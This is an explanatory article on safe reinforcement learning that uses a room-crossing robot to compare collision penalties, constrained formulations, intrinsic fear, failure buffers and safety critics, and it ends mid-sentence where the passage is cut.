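# Learning Safety Constraints from Collisions in Reinforcement Learning

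## Background: trial-and-error learning, constraints and collisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. After the agent acts, it receives a number that scores the result, and it gradually comes to favour actions that score well. Programs have learned to play Go this way, and humanoid robots have learned to walk. In a simulator, a bad trial wastes only computing time, but on a real machine it can wreck the machine or hurt someone nearby. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, traces this danger to exploration, because the agent often has to enter unknown states to learn, and an unsafe action there can cause a catastrophic failure during learning. Safe reinforcement learning is the field that tries to prevent such harm while still letting the agent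 learn.

### A robot crossing a room

Suppose a small wheeled robot must cross a room from the door to a charging dock without hitting anything. At each step, the robot's *state* consists of its position, speed and distance-sensor readings. It takes an *action*, such as turning left or speeding up, then enters its next state and receives a *reward*, a number the designers assign to the outcome, such as 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for everything else. An *episode* is one attempt, which starts at the door and ends at the dock or at a time limit. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It is usually a neural network that gives each action a probability, so the robot sometimes tries actions other than the most probable one. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, plus chance, the problem is a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical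 model in reinforcement learning.

The agent's aim is to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ at the start, and one after 17 steps is worth 0.84. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from there on. For example, a state just short of the dock has a high value.

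Each step also produces a *transition*, a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Many algorithms store transitions in a *replay buffer* and repeatedly draw training examples from it, so a single crash can affect the agent's learning long after it happens.

### Why a penalty is a poor substitute for a limit

So far the robot has no reason to avoid a chair, except that a crash may slow it down. The designers first have to decide which events in training count as damage. A *collision*, in the broad sense, is any such event, including a fall. The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward at each collision. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) noted in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, an early attempt to learn limits from failures, that low penalties can lead to reckless movement and high ones can discourage exploration.

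A collision penalty can be too small to prevent collisions, or so large that the robot learns to stand still. Suppose the direct route to the dock takes 15 steps and hits a table leg one time in twenty, while a detour takes 17 steps and never hits anything. At the discount above, the direct route's return is about 0.017 higher before any collision penalty. If the penalty is less than about a third of the arrival reward, the direct route remains the better choice and the robot will keep hitting the table leg. If the penalty is instead 100, an untrained robot that moves almost at random and hits something in half of its first crossings will average about −50. Standing still scores 0, so the policy can settle on that before the robot has ever reached the dock.

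Some penalty between these extremes works, but its size depends on how often each route ends in a collision. If the direct route clipped the table leg only one time in a hundred, the break-even penalty would be about 1.7 instead of one third. To set the penalty, the designers would need to know in advance the collision rates they were hoping the robot would discover.

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) compared a low and a high penalty for leaving the safe zone. Their simulated vehicle had to follow a winding line that swung 2.5 metres to either side of the lane's centre, but the safe zone extended only 1.8 metres. They trained the same algorithm ten times with each penalty and tested every run on 1,000 episodes. The vehicle stayed inside the safe zone in 1.8% of episodes with the low penalty and in all of them with the high penalty, but the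 high penalty raised the typical sideways error from 0.53 to 1.11 metres.

The extra error does not seem necessary for staying in the zone. The method that Yun and colleagues propose, which corrects every action to fit hard limits, also kept all episodes safe, and its error was 0.53 metres. The comparison is somewhat uneven because that method relies on a known model of the vehicle's motion. In their other test, where a quadrotor flew a loop under a ceiling, 47.3% of episodes were safe with the low penalty and 99.9% with the high one.

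In theory, a large enough penalty works. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) considers agents that also earn a bonus for keeping their actions varied. It proves that, for any tolerated level of risk, the optimal policy meets that level whenever the penalty is above some threshold. But a robot in training does not yet have an optimal policy, and the theorem does not give the threshold for a particular room. Designers might respond by choosing an enormous penalty, but *CSPO* (2026) describes how this makes policy updates noisier and can make behaviour far too cautious.

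### The constrained Markov decision process

A *constraint* is a limit on states or actions that the agent must respect however much reward it would gain by breaking it. The usual formal setting is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which takes damage out of the reward and gives it a signal of its own, the cost $c$. For the robot, $c$ is 1 at a step with a collision and 0 at any other. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the most common version as

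$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi}(\rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi}(\rho) \le \xi, \qquad V_c^{\pi}(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H} \gamma_c^{h}\, c(s_h, a_h)\right].$$

$V_r^{\pi}(\rho)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ when episodes start from states drawn at random from $\rho$. $V_c^{\pi}(\rho)$ is the same quantity for cost, with its own discount factor $\gamma_c$, over an episode that ends at step $H$, and $\xi$ is the limit on it. Designers now choose how many collisions to tolerate, which should be easier than choosing how much reward to subtract for each one.

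Many algorithms for this problem, known as Lagrangian methods, still add the cost to the reward as a penalty, but they adjust its weight during training, raising it when the cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when it does not. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), who trained a humanoid robot to keep clear of people in *FAITH*, argue that searching for a policy and a weight together is unstable. The lane-following results support this. A Lagrangian method kept 30.0% of episodes safe, and constrained policy optimisation, a well-known 2017 algorithm for the same kind of problem, kept 64.2% safe. Both varied widely from one training run to the next.

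### Average, probability, certainty

The formula above limits an average, and that may not be the thing the designers care about. They may prefer to limit the probability that an episode contains any collision at all:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[\, s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } h \le H \,\right] \le \xi,$$

where $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the set of states that count as collisions. Or they may demand that the limit hold with certainty at every step:

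$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[\, c(s_h, a_h) \le \xi \,\right] = 1 \quad \text{for all } h.$$

With $\xi = 0$, this means no collisions, ever.

A robot that brushes a chair once in 5 of every 100 crossings averages 0.05 collisions per crossing. So does a robot that gets stuck in a corner in 1 of every 100 crossings and bumps the wall five times before it comes free. But the chance that a crossing involves any collision is 5% for the first robot and 1% for the second.

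The average number of collisions is never smaller than the probability of having at least one, so a cap on the average also caps the probability. This gives designers a conservative alternative to constraining the probability directly, which Wachi and colleagues call quite challenging. The guarantee holds only if the cost is undiscounted. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a collision at step 200 counts as only 0.13, and a cap of 0.05 would allow a policy that crashes at that step in more than a third of its episodes. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) argues more broadly that capping the average cost is an indirect approach, and that methods built on it often fail to keep the probability of entering an unsafe region below a set bound.

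A probability limit can also be misleading if it applies to single steps. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety in three levels: encouraged, satisfied with a given probability at each step, and guaranteed. Even if that probability were exactly 99.9%, a robot would have only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation, if the steps were independent.

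Wachi and colleagues note that stricter safety limits usually lower the reward, and that sometimes no policy can meet them. Zhang and colleagues pushed a simulated humanoid robot at the start of each episode, next to a zone that stood for a person. The robot stayed out of the zone in 21.5% of episodes without any safety mechanism, and in 85.5% with theirs. In some of the remaining episodes, the push may have been too hard for the robot to avoid the zone. For states in which no action avoids harm, their formulation replaces the limit with the goal of minimizing harm, and the robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the person. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits where a single violation would be catastrophic, and softer ones for exploration in simulation.

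The designers must also decide when the limit starts to apply. According to Wachi and colleagues, one class of algorithms aims to reach the required level of safety only after convergence, that is, once the policy has stopped changing. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, give the example of a self-driving car, which should avoid crashes during training as well as on the road. A robot that learns in the real world can collide with things while it is still learning, so a guarantee that starts after training comes too late.

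### What the designers cannot write down

All these formulas take the cost or the set of unsafe states as given, and designers can often supply it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda for the field, describes a robot helicopter with a hard-coded rule to override the policy and climb when the ground is too close. The paper argues that such rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, which becomes less likely as agents act in more complex surroundings. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly distinguishes explicit constraints, which have a formula that a program can check, from implicit ones, which have no accurate formula, so a program has to learn to recognise violations.

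The robot in the room has an explicit constraint to stay 20 centimetres from the walls. But the room may also contain hazards that nobody listed, such as a rug on which the wheels slip or a glass door that the distance sensor does not register. The robot or its designers will have to learn about these another way. An expert could label dangerous moves, but only those the expert already recognises. A simulation could reveal the hazards if somebody had modelled them. Collisions provide the most direct evidence, and learning from them requires no model of the room, only a *damage signal*, a yes-or-no report after each step of whether damage occurred.

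A collision signal marks the moment of impact, but it doesn't show which earlier choice caused the collision or where else the same thing could happen. Turning this signal into a usable constraint takes five steps.

1. **Record the incident.** The robot drives into the glass door. The training system has to keep the state, the action and the damage signal where later experience will not crowd them out.
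2. **Decide what was to blame.** The last action before impact is often not the mistake. Pham and colleagues give the case of an agent that is still accelerating after it has passed its minimum braking distance: it has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid doing so. The record therefore has to reach back to *danger states*, those from which a collision can follow within a few steps, and to the actions that led into them.
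3. **Generalise to similar cases.** The robot will almost never return to exactly the same position at exactly the same speed. A ban on that one state would prevent nothing, whereas a ban on everything that resembles it might close off half the room.
4. **Enforce the result.** A *safety filter* checks each action that the policy proposes and replaces those it predicts to be unsafe. The prediction can come from a *safety critic*, a trained model that estimates the probability of a future collision, or from explicit rules and a model of the environment, in which case the filter is a *shield*.
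5. **Revise it.** Someone moves the furniture, or the robot generalised badly in the first place. The constraints may then allow an unsafe action, a *missed danger*, which comes to light at the next collision. They may also block a safe one, a *wrongly forbidden action*, and that error can persist indefinitely, because the robot no longer tries the action.

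## From a collision to a lasting record of danger

When the robot drives into the glass door, the replay buffer gains one transition with a damage signal of 1. But the mistake that led to the crash often happened several steps earlier, in a transition with a damage signal of 0.

Collisions also become rarer as the agent improves. *Learning From Failures* (Miao, 2026) describes early robot training as dominated by collisions and falls. A competent robot may cross the room hundreds of times between crashes, so each new crash is one transition among thousands.

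Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) note in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* that a failed trial often ends early and that its measurements can be scarce or corrupted. If a fall shuts down a walking robot's motors, the log may record only that the robot fell.

### Why a deep Q-network forgets its crashes

An early method for turning crashes into something more durable is *intrinsic fear*, first posted online in 2016. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, designed it to fix a fault in the deep Q-network, or DQN, a standard algorithm of the time. A DQN is a neural network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. To train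 the network, the algorithm draws transitions from the replay buffer and moves each estimate towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state.

A table with a separate entry for every state would preserve what was learned from a crash indefinitely, because updating one entry doesn't change the others. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so each update also shifts its estimates for states outside the current batch. Once the robot has learned to avoid the glass door, new transitions push the old crashes out of the buffer. The network then trains only on safe driving, with no data to correct its estimates near the door. If those estimates drift upwards, the robot goes back and crashes again.

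Keeping every transition in the buffer would only slow this down, since the share of crashes in the training data would still shrink toward zero. A larger collision penalty has the same weakness, because the penalty disappears from the data along with the transitions that contain it.

Lipton and colleagues built a small game, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward at each step equals the position, but a player who goes past either end falls off and the episode ends. The solution is to move right below some height and left above it. A DQN quickly found a good policy, but as training continued it switched to moving right from every position, and the player kept falling off.

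The same thing happened in Cart-Pole, a classic exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN settled into failing at a constant rate.

### The fear model

Intrinsic fear requires designers only to recognise a catastrophe once it has happened and to choose a *fear radius* $k_r$, the number of steps before it that count as dangerous. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the algorithm copies the last $k_r$ states into a *danger buffer* and the earlier ones into a *safe buffer*. With a radius of 5, a robot that hits the door on step 40 contributes 5 danger states and 35 safe ones. If the crash comes before step 5, the whole episode goes into the danger buffer. States from stretches of driving without a crash also go into the safe buffer. Because catastrophes are infrequent, the danger buffer can keep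 the danger states from every one.

A second neural network, the *fear model* $F$, then learns to tell the two kinds of state apart. After every step it trains on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer, with label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with label 0. Its output for a state is a number between 0 and 1, which the algorithm subtracts from the DQN's learning target:

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s').$$

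The *fear factor* $\lambda$ sets how much danger counts against reward. (Lipton and colleagues leave out the discount factor here.) If $s'$ is a catastrophe, the episode ends and the target is $r - \lambda$. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ gradually from zero because Lipton and colleagues found that this made training with large factors more stable.

The agent now has an incentive to turn back several steps before the crash. This incentive persists after the crashes stop because the fear model keeps training on old danger states, even when the replay buffer no longer contains any danger states.

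Half-and-half sampling also makes the fear model $F$ overstate the probability of a crash, though $F$ can still rank states by danger. Suppose 1% of the states the robot visits are danger states. For a state equally typical of both buffers, $F$ will output about 0.5, although only one such state in a hundred is dangerous. The labels are rough as well, since a harmless state goes into the danger buffer if it comes just before a crash.

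### Results on toy problems and Atari games

On Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor that reached its full value of 40 after 1,000 steps. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. A short radius is enough here because the player can reverse direction at once. Five steps cover about a twentieth of the hill.

Cart-Pole needed a radius of 20. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. On the bad runs, the fear model gave a nonzero output only for the five moves before a failure, when it was too late to save the pole. On the good runs, its output was often between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent could distinguish mildly dangerous states from hopeless ones. The right radius therefore depends on how long the agent needs to recover, which the designers may not know in advance.

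The team then tested three Atari games, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5, and counted each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, where the player steers a ship among rocks, intrinsic fear raised the score and reduced deaths. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, an ordinary DQN scored no points in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly. Intrinsic fear improved learning speed more than safety in Freeway, since the ordinary agent had never found out that crossing the road earns points.

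In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the score rose but the catastrophe rate stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have reached a style of play in which trading lives for points is worthwhile. This is possible because intrinsic fear uses its lasting memory of danger to impose a penalty, $\lambda F$, rather than a strict limit, and enough reward can outweigh that penalty.

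Lipton and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, replaying crashes more often without changing the learning target, and found no improvement over the plain DQN on the toy problems. A replayed crash corrects the estimate for the last state before impact. That correction spreads back through the targets one step at a time, so the algorithm also needs transitions from the earlier steps. The fear radius directly marks those earlier states as dangerous.

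Later evidence on sampling is mixed. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) compared eight live mice with a simulated mouse that had to reach a goal without being caught by a robot predator. The live mice avoided the predator after it hit them once with a puff of air, while the simulated mouse typically needed several encounters. Prioritised experience replay, a standard technique that samples the most instructive transitions more often, sped up learning but barely changed the simulated mouse's behaviour. In runs of 5,000 steps, the simulated mouse performed best when half of every batch were negative experiences, the same proportion as in intrinsic fear.

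This need not contradict the earlier failure, because the simulated mouse planned a few steps ahead with a *world model*, a trained model that predicts what the agent will observe after an action. It may therefore have been able to use a marked capture at earlier steps without danger labels. Even so, for their long runs Han and colleagues relied mainly on multiplying the penalty in each stored bad experience by 200. Smaller multiples had little effect, and larger ones slowed training without much benefit. With the multiple of 200, the simulated mouse took more varied routes and kept closer to the walls. The researchers mainly measured how closely it resembled real mice, so the results do not show how many captures the change prevented.

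### What the theorems guarantee

Subtracting fear from the target changes what the agent is trying to maximise, so it might settle on a worse policy than before. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Let $\eta_M(\pi)$ be the average reward per step of policy $\pi$ in the original problem $M$, with every reward between 0 and 1. Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy for that problem and $\tilde\pi$ an optimal policy once the fear penalty applies. If $\pi^*$ is in a danger state at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, then

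$$\eta_M(\tilde\pi) \ge \eta_M(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon.$$

The proof starts with the old optimal policy $\pi^*$, which loses at most $\lambda$ in each danger state under the fear penalty, so it still averages at least $\eta_M(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon$. The new policy $\tilde\pi$ is optimal under the penalty, so it does at least as well, and removing the penalty cannot lower its score.

The strength of this guarantee depends on $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$. With $\lambda = 40$, as in Adventure Seeker, and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss can be as large as 0.4, where the highest possible average is 1. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.025, or one step in 40, the bound is 1 and rules out nothing. An optimal player in Adventure Seeker may well exceed that share, because the reward keeps rising up to the edge, so the best position is as close to the edge as the noise allows. For the Atari setting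 of $\lambda = 0.5$, if rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is only 0.005.

A robot can lose all its reward even when the loss is well within the bound. Suppose the charging dock stands next to the glass door, and a crossing takes 100 steps, one of which passes through a danger state. The robot earns 1 for docking, an average of 0.01 per step, but a fear factor of 40 adds a penalty of 40 for the dangerous step, so the robot will never dock. The theorem still holds, because the loss of 0.01 per step is far below the bound of 0.4. The guarantee is therefore useful only if optimal behaviour almost never comes near danger, and designers who do not yet know the optimal policy have to assume this. The theorem also limits only the loss of reward, not the number of catastrophes.

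It also assumes a perfect fear model. A second theorem covers one learned from $N$ labelled states. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average loss from its errors is

$$O\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_{\text{plan}}}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)+\log\frac1\delta}{N}+\frac{\gamma-\gamma_{\text{plan}}}{1-\gamma_{\text{plan}}}\right).$$

Here $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of fear models is. The discount factor $\gamma_{\text{plan}}$ is one that the agent may set below the true one to look less far ahead. If the two discount factors are equal, the second term disappears and the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

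The constant hidden in the $O$ is large. The proof uses a factor of 3,200, so with $\lambda = 40$, a VC dimension of 100 and 95% confidence, it takes about 130 million labelled states to bring the bound below 0.1. The agents in the experiments learned from far fewer catastrophes than this suggests, so the theorem explains little of their success. The theorem also assumes that the labelled states are typical of those the final policy will visit. The policy keeps changing during training, and in an appendix Lipton and colleagues add a term to the bound to account for this shift.

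### Other ways of storing failures

Methods newer than the DQN still store failures separately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a safe and an unsafe buffer to train a safety critic, for much the same reason as in 2016. As the policy improves, unsafe events become rarer, and a critic trained on a single mixed buffer stops detecting failures it once detected.

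*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a much shorter memory, which stores unsafe states only from the previous version of the policy. When the agent enters a new state, the method compares that state with the ten most similar states in memory and adds a cost that increases with the similarity. This is meant to correct cost estimates that are too low in dangerous regions. On four simulated running tasks with a speed limit, the agents stayed within the cost limit throughout training.

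The team also replaced the memory with a fixed extra cost in every state. Performance fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3. Resemblance to past failures therefore seems to matter, since general pessimism does not explain the benefit. A short memory keeps the stored states relevant to what the agent is doing now, and the method also limits how far the policy can change in one update. But the memory no longer covers hazards that the agent stopped hitting several updates ago, which is the situation in which the DQN failed.

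Both approaches store individual states. Miao argues that the warning signs of a failure often span several steps, as when a stumble builds up, and that replaying single transitions at random loses them. Miao's method saves the last $K$ steps of every failed episode as one event. At each step, the policy proposes five or ten candidate actions, and the method looks up the worst past failures that began from similar states. It scores a candidate lower the more it resembles what the robot did then and the higher its estimated risk, and picks the candidate with the highest score. The memory affects the robot's next move directly, whereas intrinsic fear affects it only after the DQN has learned from the changed target.

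Miao tested this on four simulated walking robots, in which an episode ends as soon as the robot is about to fall. For the humanoid, between 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, the average episode lasted 829 steps with the failure memory and 431 without it, out of a possible 1,000. Those 100,000 steps therefore contained about 120 episodes instead of 230, so the robot must have fallen far less often. Across several algorithms and robots, the method reached the same performance with about a third less data on average.

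### Learning fear from 38 examples

All these methods require the agent to experience failures itself. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to instil fear of danger in advance, much as a parent warns a child about a hot stove. Their agent had to walk along a simulated pavement to a goal, seeing only what was in front of it. Stepping into the street ended the episode without any penalty, so an ordinary algorithm received no sign that anything had gone wrong.

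The team prepared 38 short sequences in which the agent approaches the street within three actions, and 38 in which it does not. A neural network with a memory learned to tell them apart. During training, the network compared the agent's latest three images with the stored sequences and reduced the reward whenever the match with the dangerous sequences exceeded a threshold.

Episodes could last at most 150 steps. Without fear, they averaged 115. The average rose to 129 with a low threshold (0.25), which punishes even a loose resemblance to danger, and to 135 with a middle one (0.60). With a high threshold (0.95) it was only 108, so defining danger too narrowly gave no protection. The agents' average task reward was 0.001 or less at every threshold, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that could draw on a known optimal policy. They had mostly learned to stay alive a little longer and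 almost never reached the goal. Most episodes that ended before the limit must therefore have ended in the street, so the agents still died often while they were learning.

A simpler version that compared single images averaged 61 steps, worse than using no fear. It subtracted a small amount of reward in every state, even safe ones, so the quickest way for the agent to stop losing reward was to walk into the street. Intrinsic fear has some protection against this, because the agent loses the full $\lambda$ in the catastrophe itself. But any method that penalizes states that look dangerous has to keep the penalty very close to zero in safe states.

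### Learning which steps to blame

A fear radius marks every state inside it as equally dangerous, and the designers have to guess its length. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) instead trains a neural network to estimate how much each step contributed to a violation. The network learns from labels on whole *trajectories*, the sequences of states and actions that make up an episode or its opening part. Each label records only whether a violation had occurred by the end of the trajectory. If the first 20 steps are labelled acceptable and the first 40 are not, a violation occurred between steps 21 and 40, and the network has to infer where.

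It does this by writing the probability that there has been no violation as a product with one factor for each step:

$$\hat P(\text{no violation in steps } 0 \text{ to } T-1) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \hat P^{\Delta}_t, \qquad 0 \le \hat P^{\Delta}_t \le 1.$$

A factor near 1 means the step adds hardly any evidence of a violation. Suppose four steps have factors of 0.99, 0.98, 0.30 and 0.97. The product is 0.28, so the network classifies the trajectory as probably unsafe, almost entirely because of the third step. Training adjusts the factors until the products match the labels. A step that is also common in acceptable trajectories ends up with a factor near 1, even when it occurs in an unsafe one.

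Because no factor exceeds 1, the probability can never increase. The method therefore suits violations that later actions cannot undo, such as collisions.

Low and colleagues then use the factors in place of a known cost and train the policy so that at least 90% of its trajectories should be acceptable. They tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks in which a trajectory became unacceptable once it contained more than 25 costly steps. The method was not given the individual costs or the number 25. After pre-training on existing data and about 2,600 to 8,800 further labelled trajectories per task, the average cost was below 25 on all 12 tasks.

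The method usually assigned the most blame to the five steps just after the running total passed 25, which is about the right place but slightly late. For a collision, that would be around the moment of impact, which a damage signal already marks. The decision that made the crash unavoidable could come well before impact, and a later stage of training would still have to pass the warning back to that decision. The method is more useful when nobody can report damage step by step and a person can only judge whether a whole run was acceptable. Low and colleagues describe the learned factors as stand-ins that are useful for control and do not claim to recover the true costs.

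### When a crash yields no measurement

Marco and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the only information from a failed trial is that it failed. Their four-legged robot, Solo, had to learn to jump as high as possible. Higher jumps draw more electric current. If the motors draw too much, the voltage drops, the control boards shut all the motors down and the robot crashes. The learning algorithm received the jump height and the peak currents of the eight motors after a successful jump, but neither after a crash.

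The usual workaround is to give each failure a fixed bad score, which brings back the problem of choosing a penalty. Marco and colleagues instead modelled the total peak current $g(x)$ as a function of the controller settings $x$, with an unknown limit $c$ above which the robot crashes. They used a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a best guess and an uncertainty for every setting, including those that nobody has tried. A success tells the model roughly what the current was, and that it was below $c$. A failure tells it only that the current would have been above $c$, with every higher value equally likely. The probability that a new setting is safe is then

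$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right),$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the best guess for the current, $\sigma(x)$ its uncertainty and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. The method estimates $c$ from the same trials, and it keeps the estimate above the highest current measured in any successful jump. To choose the next setting, it weighs the improvement it expects in the jump against the probability of a crash.

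Over 50 jumps, the robot failed at least ten times, mostly at settings that made the motors respond too strongly. Its best jump raised the body to 0.78 metres, compared with 0.65 metres after careful manual tuning of the same robot. The method estimated the limit at 112.34 amperes. If it then predicts that a new setting will draw 100 amperes, with an uncertainty of 10, the formula gives an 89% chance that the jump will succeed.

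Marco and colleagues point out that engineers can store the learned limit and use it in later safety mechanisms. The limit is an unusually compact record of the crashes, and a person can check it. But the estimate depends on how close to the limit the successful and failed trials came, and the best jump drew only about 104 amperes. Designers must also suspect the cause of failure beforehand and be able to measure it in successful trials. If a slippery floor had caused the crashes, a model of motor current would not have revealed it.

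On a mathematical test problem with ten adjustable settings, 78% of the trials were safe, compared with 50% to 53% for three ways of assigning penalty scores to failures. Another method, which recorded only success or failure, had 86% safe trials. But it was more cautious, searching only near its starting point, and on two other test problems it missed better solutions elsewhere.

### Separate roles for successes and collisions

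A collision shows the agent what to avoid but not what to do instead. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, built their method around this difference. They trained a wheeled robot to reach a target in cluttered rooms using a laser range sensor and no map. The training was *offline*, meaning the robot learned from a fixed data set without trying anything new. An existing navigation policy had produced the data in a simulated room of 10 by 10 metres. They put transitions from runs that reached the target in one set and transitions from runs that ended in a collision in another.

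The algorithm trains an estimate of how good each state and action is, and a policy that learns to copy actions from the data, with each action weighted by $\exp(\beta A)$. $A$ is the *advantage*, or how much better the action is than what is typical in that state, and $\beta$ is a constant. The weight is always positive. With $\beta = 1$, an action whose advantage is $-1$ still has a weight of 0.37, so if collisions are in the data, the policy copies some of the moves that led to them.

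Wang and colleagues therefore use collisions to train the value estimate but never the policy. Bad outcomes lower the estimated value of dangerous actions. The policy copies only actions from successful runs, and gives the least weight to those whose estimated values have been lowered.

The data set held 200,000 samples, nine from successful runs for every one from a collision. But collisions made up only 1.5% of each batch for the value estimate, or about 4 samples in a batch of 256. The team kept this share low so that the robot would not become too cautious. In intrinsic fear, half of each batch consists of danger states, but those batches train a separate fear model, whose influence the designers can adjust with $\lambda$. The robot's collision samples are used directly in the value estimate that also guides it to its target.

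The team compared four methods in the original room and two new rooms. The table gives each method's average rates across all three rooms and its collision rate in the most difficult one.

| Training method | Collisions, all rooms | Collisions, hardest room | Target reached, all rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying successful runs | 13.11% | 30.67% | 82.22% |
| Offline learning, successes only | 12.33% | 27.40% | 83.27% |
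| Offline learning, collisions mixed in | 14.80% | 32.40% | 80.80% |
| Offline learning, separate roles | 10.89% | 25.33% | 85.33% |

Simply mixing the collisions in was worse than leaving them out. Separate roles gave the lowest collision rate in every room. The advantage over training on successes alone is only 1.4 percentage points, which is less than the variation that Wang and colleagues report for either method, so it could be due to chance. The 3.9-point advantage over naive mixing is more convincing. However, collisions made up about a tenth of the data in naive mixing, compared with 1.5% with separate roles, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from protecting the policy and how much from using fewer collisions.

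*FAR* (2026) applies the same division to a robot that tries again after a failure. It keeps expert demonstrations, successful attempts and failures in three separate buffers, and the policy learns only from the first two. The successful attempts include those in which the robot failed and then recovered. These give the policy examples of good actions in states where it previously went wrong, which a record of the crash alone could not provide.

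## Trained risk estimates that override the agent

A large enough reward can outweigh the intrinsic fear penalty. A safety critic avoids this by estimating risk separately from reward. If the estimated risk of a proposed action is above a threshold, the robot takes a different action, regardless of the first action's expected reward.

### How one crash spreads backwards

The critic is a neural network whose output $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$ is a discounted probability that a collision follows action $a$ in state $s$. It learns from the rule

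$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the state $s_t$ is a collision and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is a discount factor used only for risk. The expectation averages over the possible next states and the actions the agent would take there. The factor $(1-c_t)$ stops the calculation at a collision, because the episode ends there.

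Suppose the robot drives straight into the glass door and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.8. The crash has a risk of 1. When the algorithm next trains on the transition just before the crash, it moves the risk estimate for that transition towards 0.8. The estimate for the step before that moves towards 0.64, and the estimates for earlier steps towards 0.51, 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. As in a DQN, the risk spreads back one step at a time, so reaching the early steps takes several rounds of training but no further crashes.

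If the robot often turns away two steps before the door, the critic's risk estimates for the earlier steps fall because the expectation averages those escapes with the crash. Unlike a fear radius, a critic can therefore reflect that most approaches to the door end harmlessly.

With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, the output would be the probability of a collision in the rest of the episode. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) plotted the critic's output for several values of $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$. At higher values, the estimated risk rose more gradually towards an obstacle, which gave an earlier warning. When $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ was too close to 1, the estimated risk spread over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart.

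### Where the override begins

A threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ turns the estimate into a constraint: the agent may take action $a$ in state $s$ only if $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) \le \varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$. In one of their tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3. A certain crash five steps ahead then has a risk of $0.8^5 = 0.33$ and triggers the override, while one six steps ahead has a risk of 0.26 and does not. A crash with a probability of one half triggers it only two steps ahead, where the risk is $0.5 \times 0.8^2 = 0.32$. In general, a crash of probability $p$ that lies $k$ steps ahead triggers the override if

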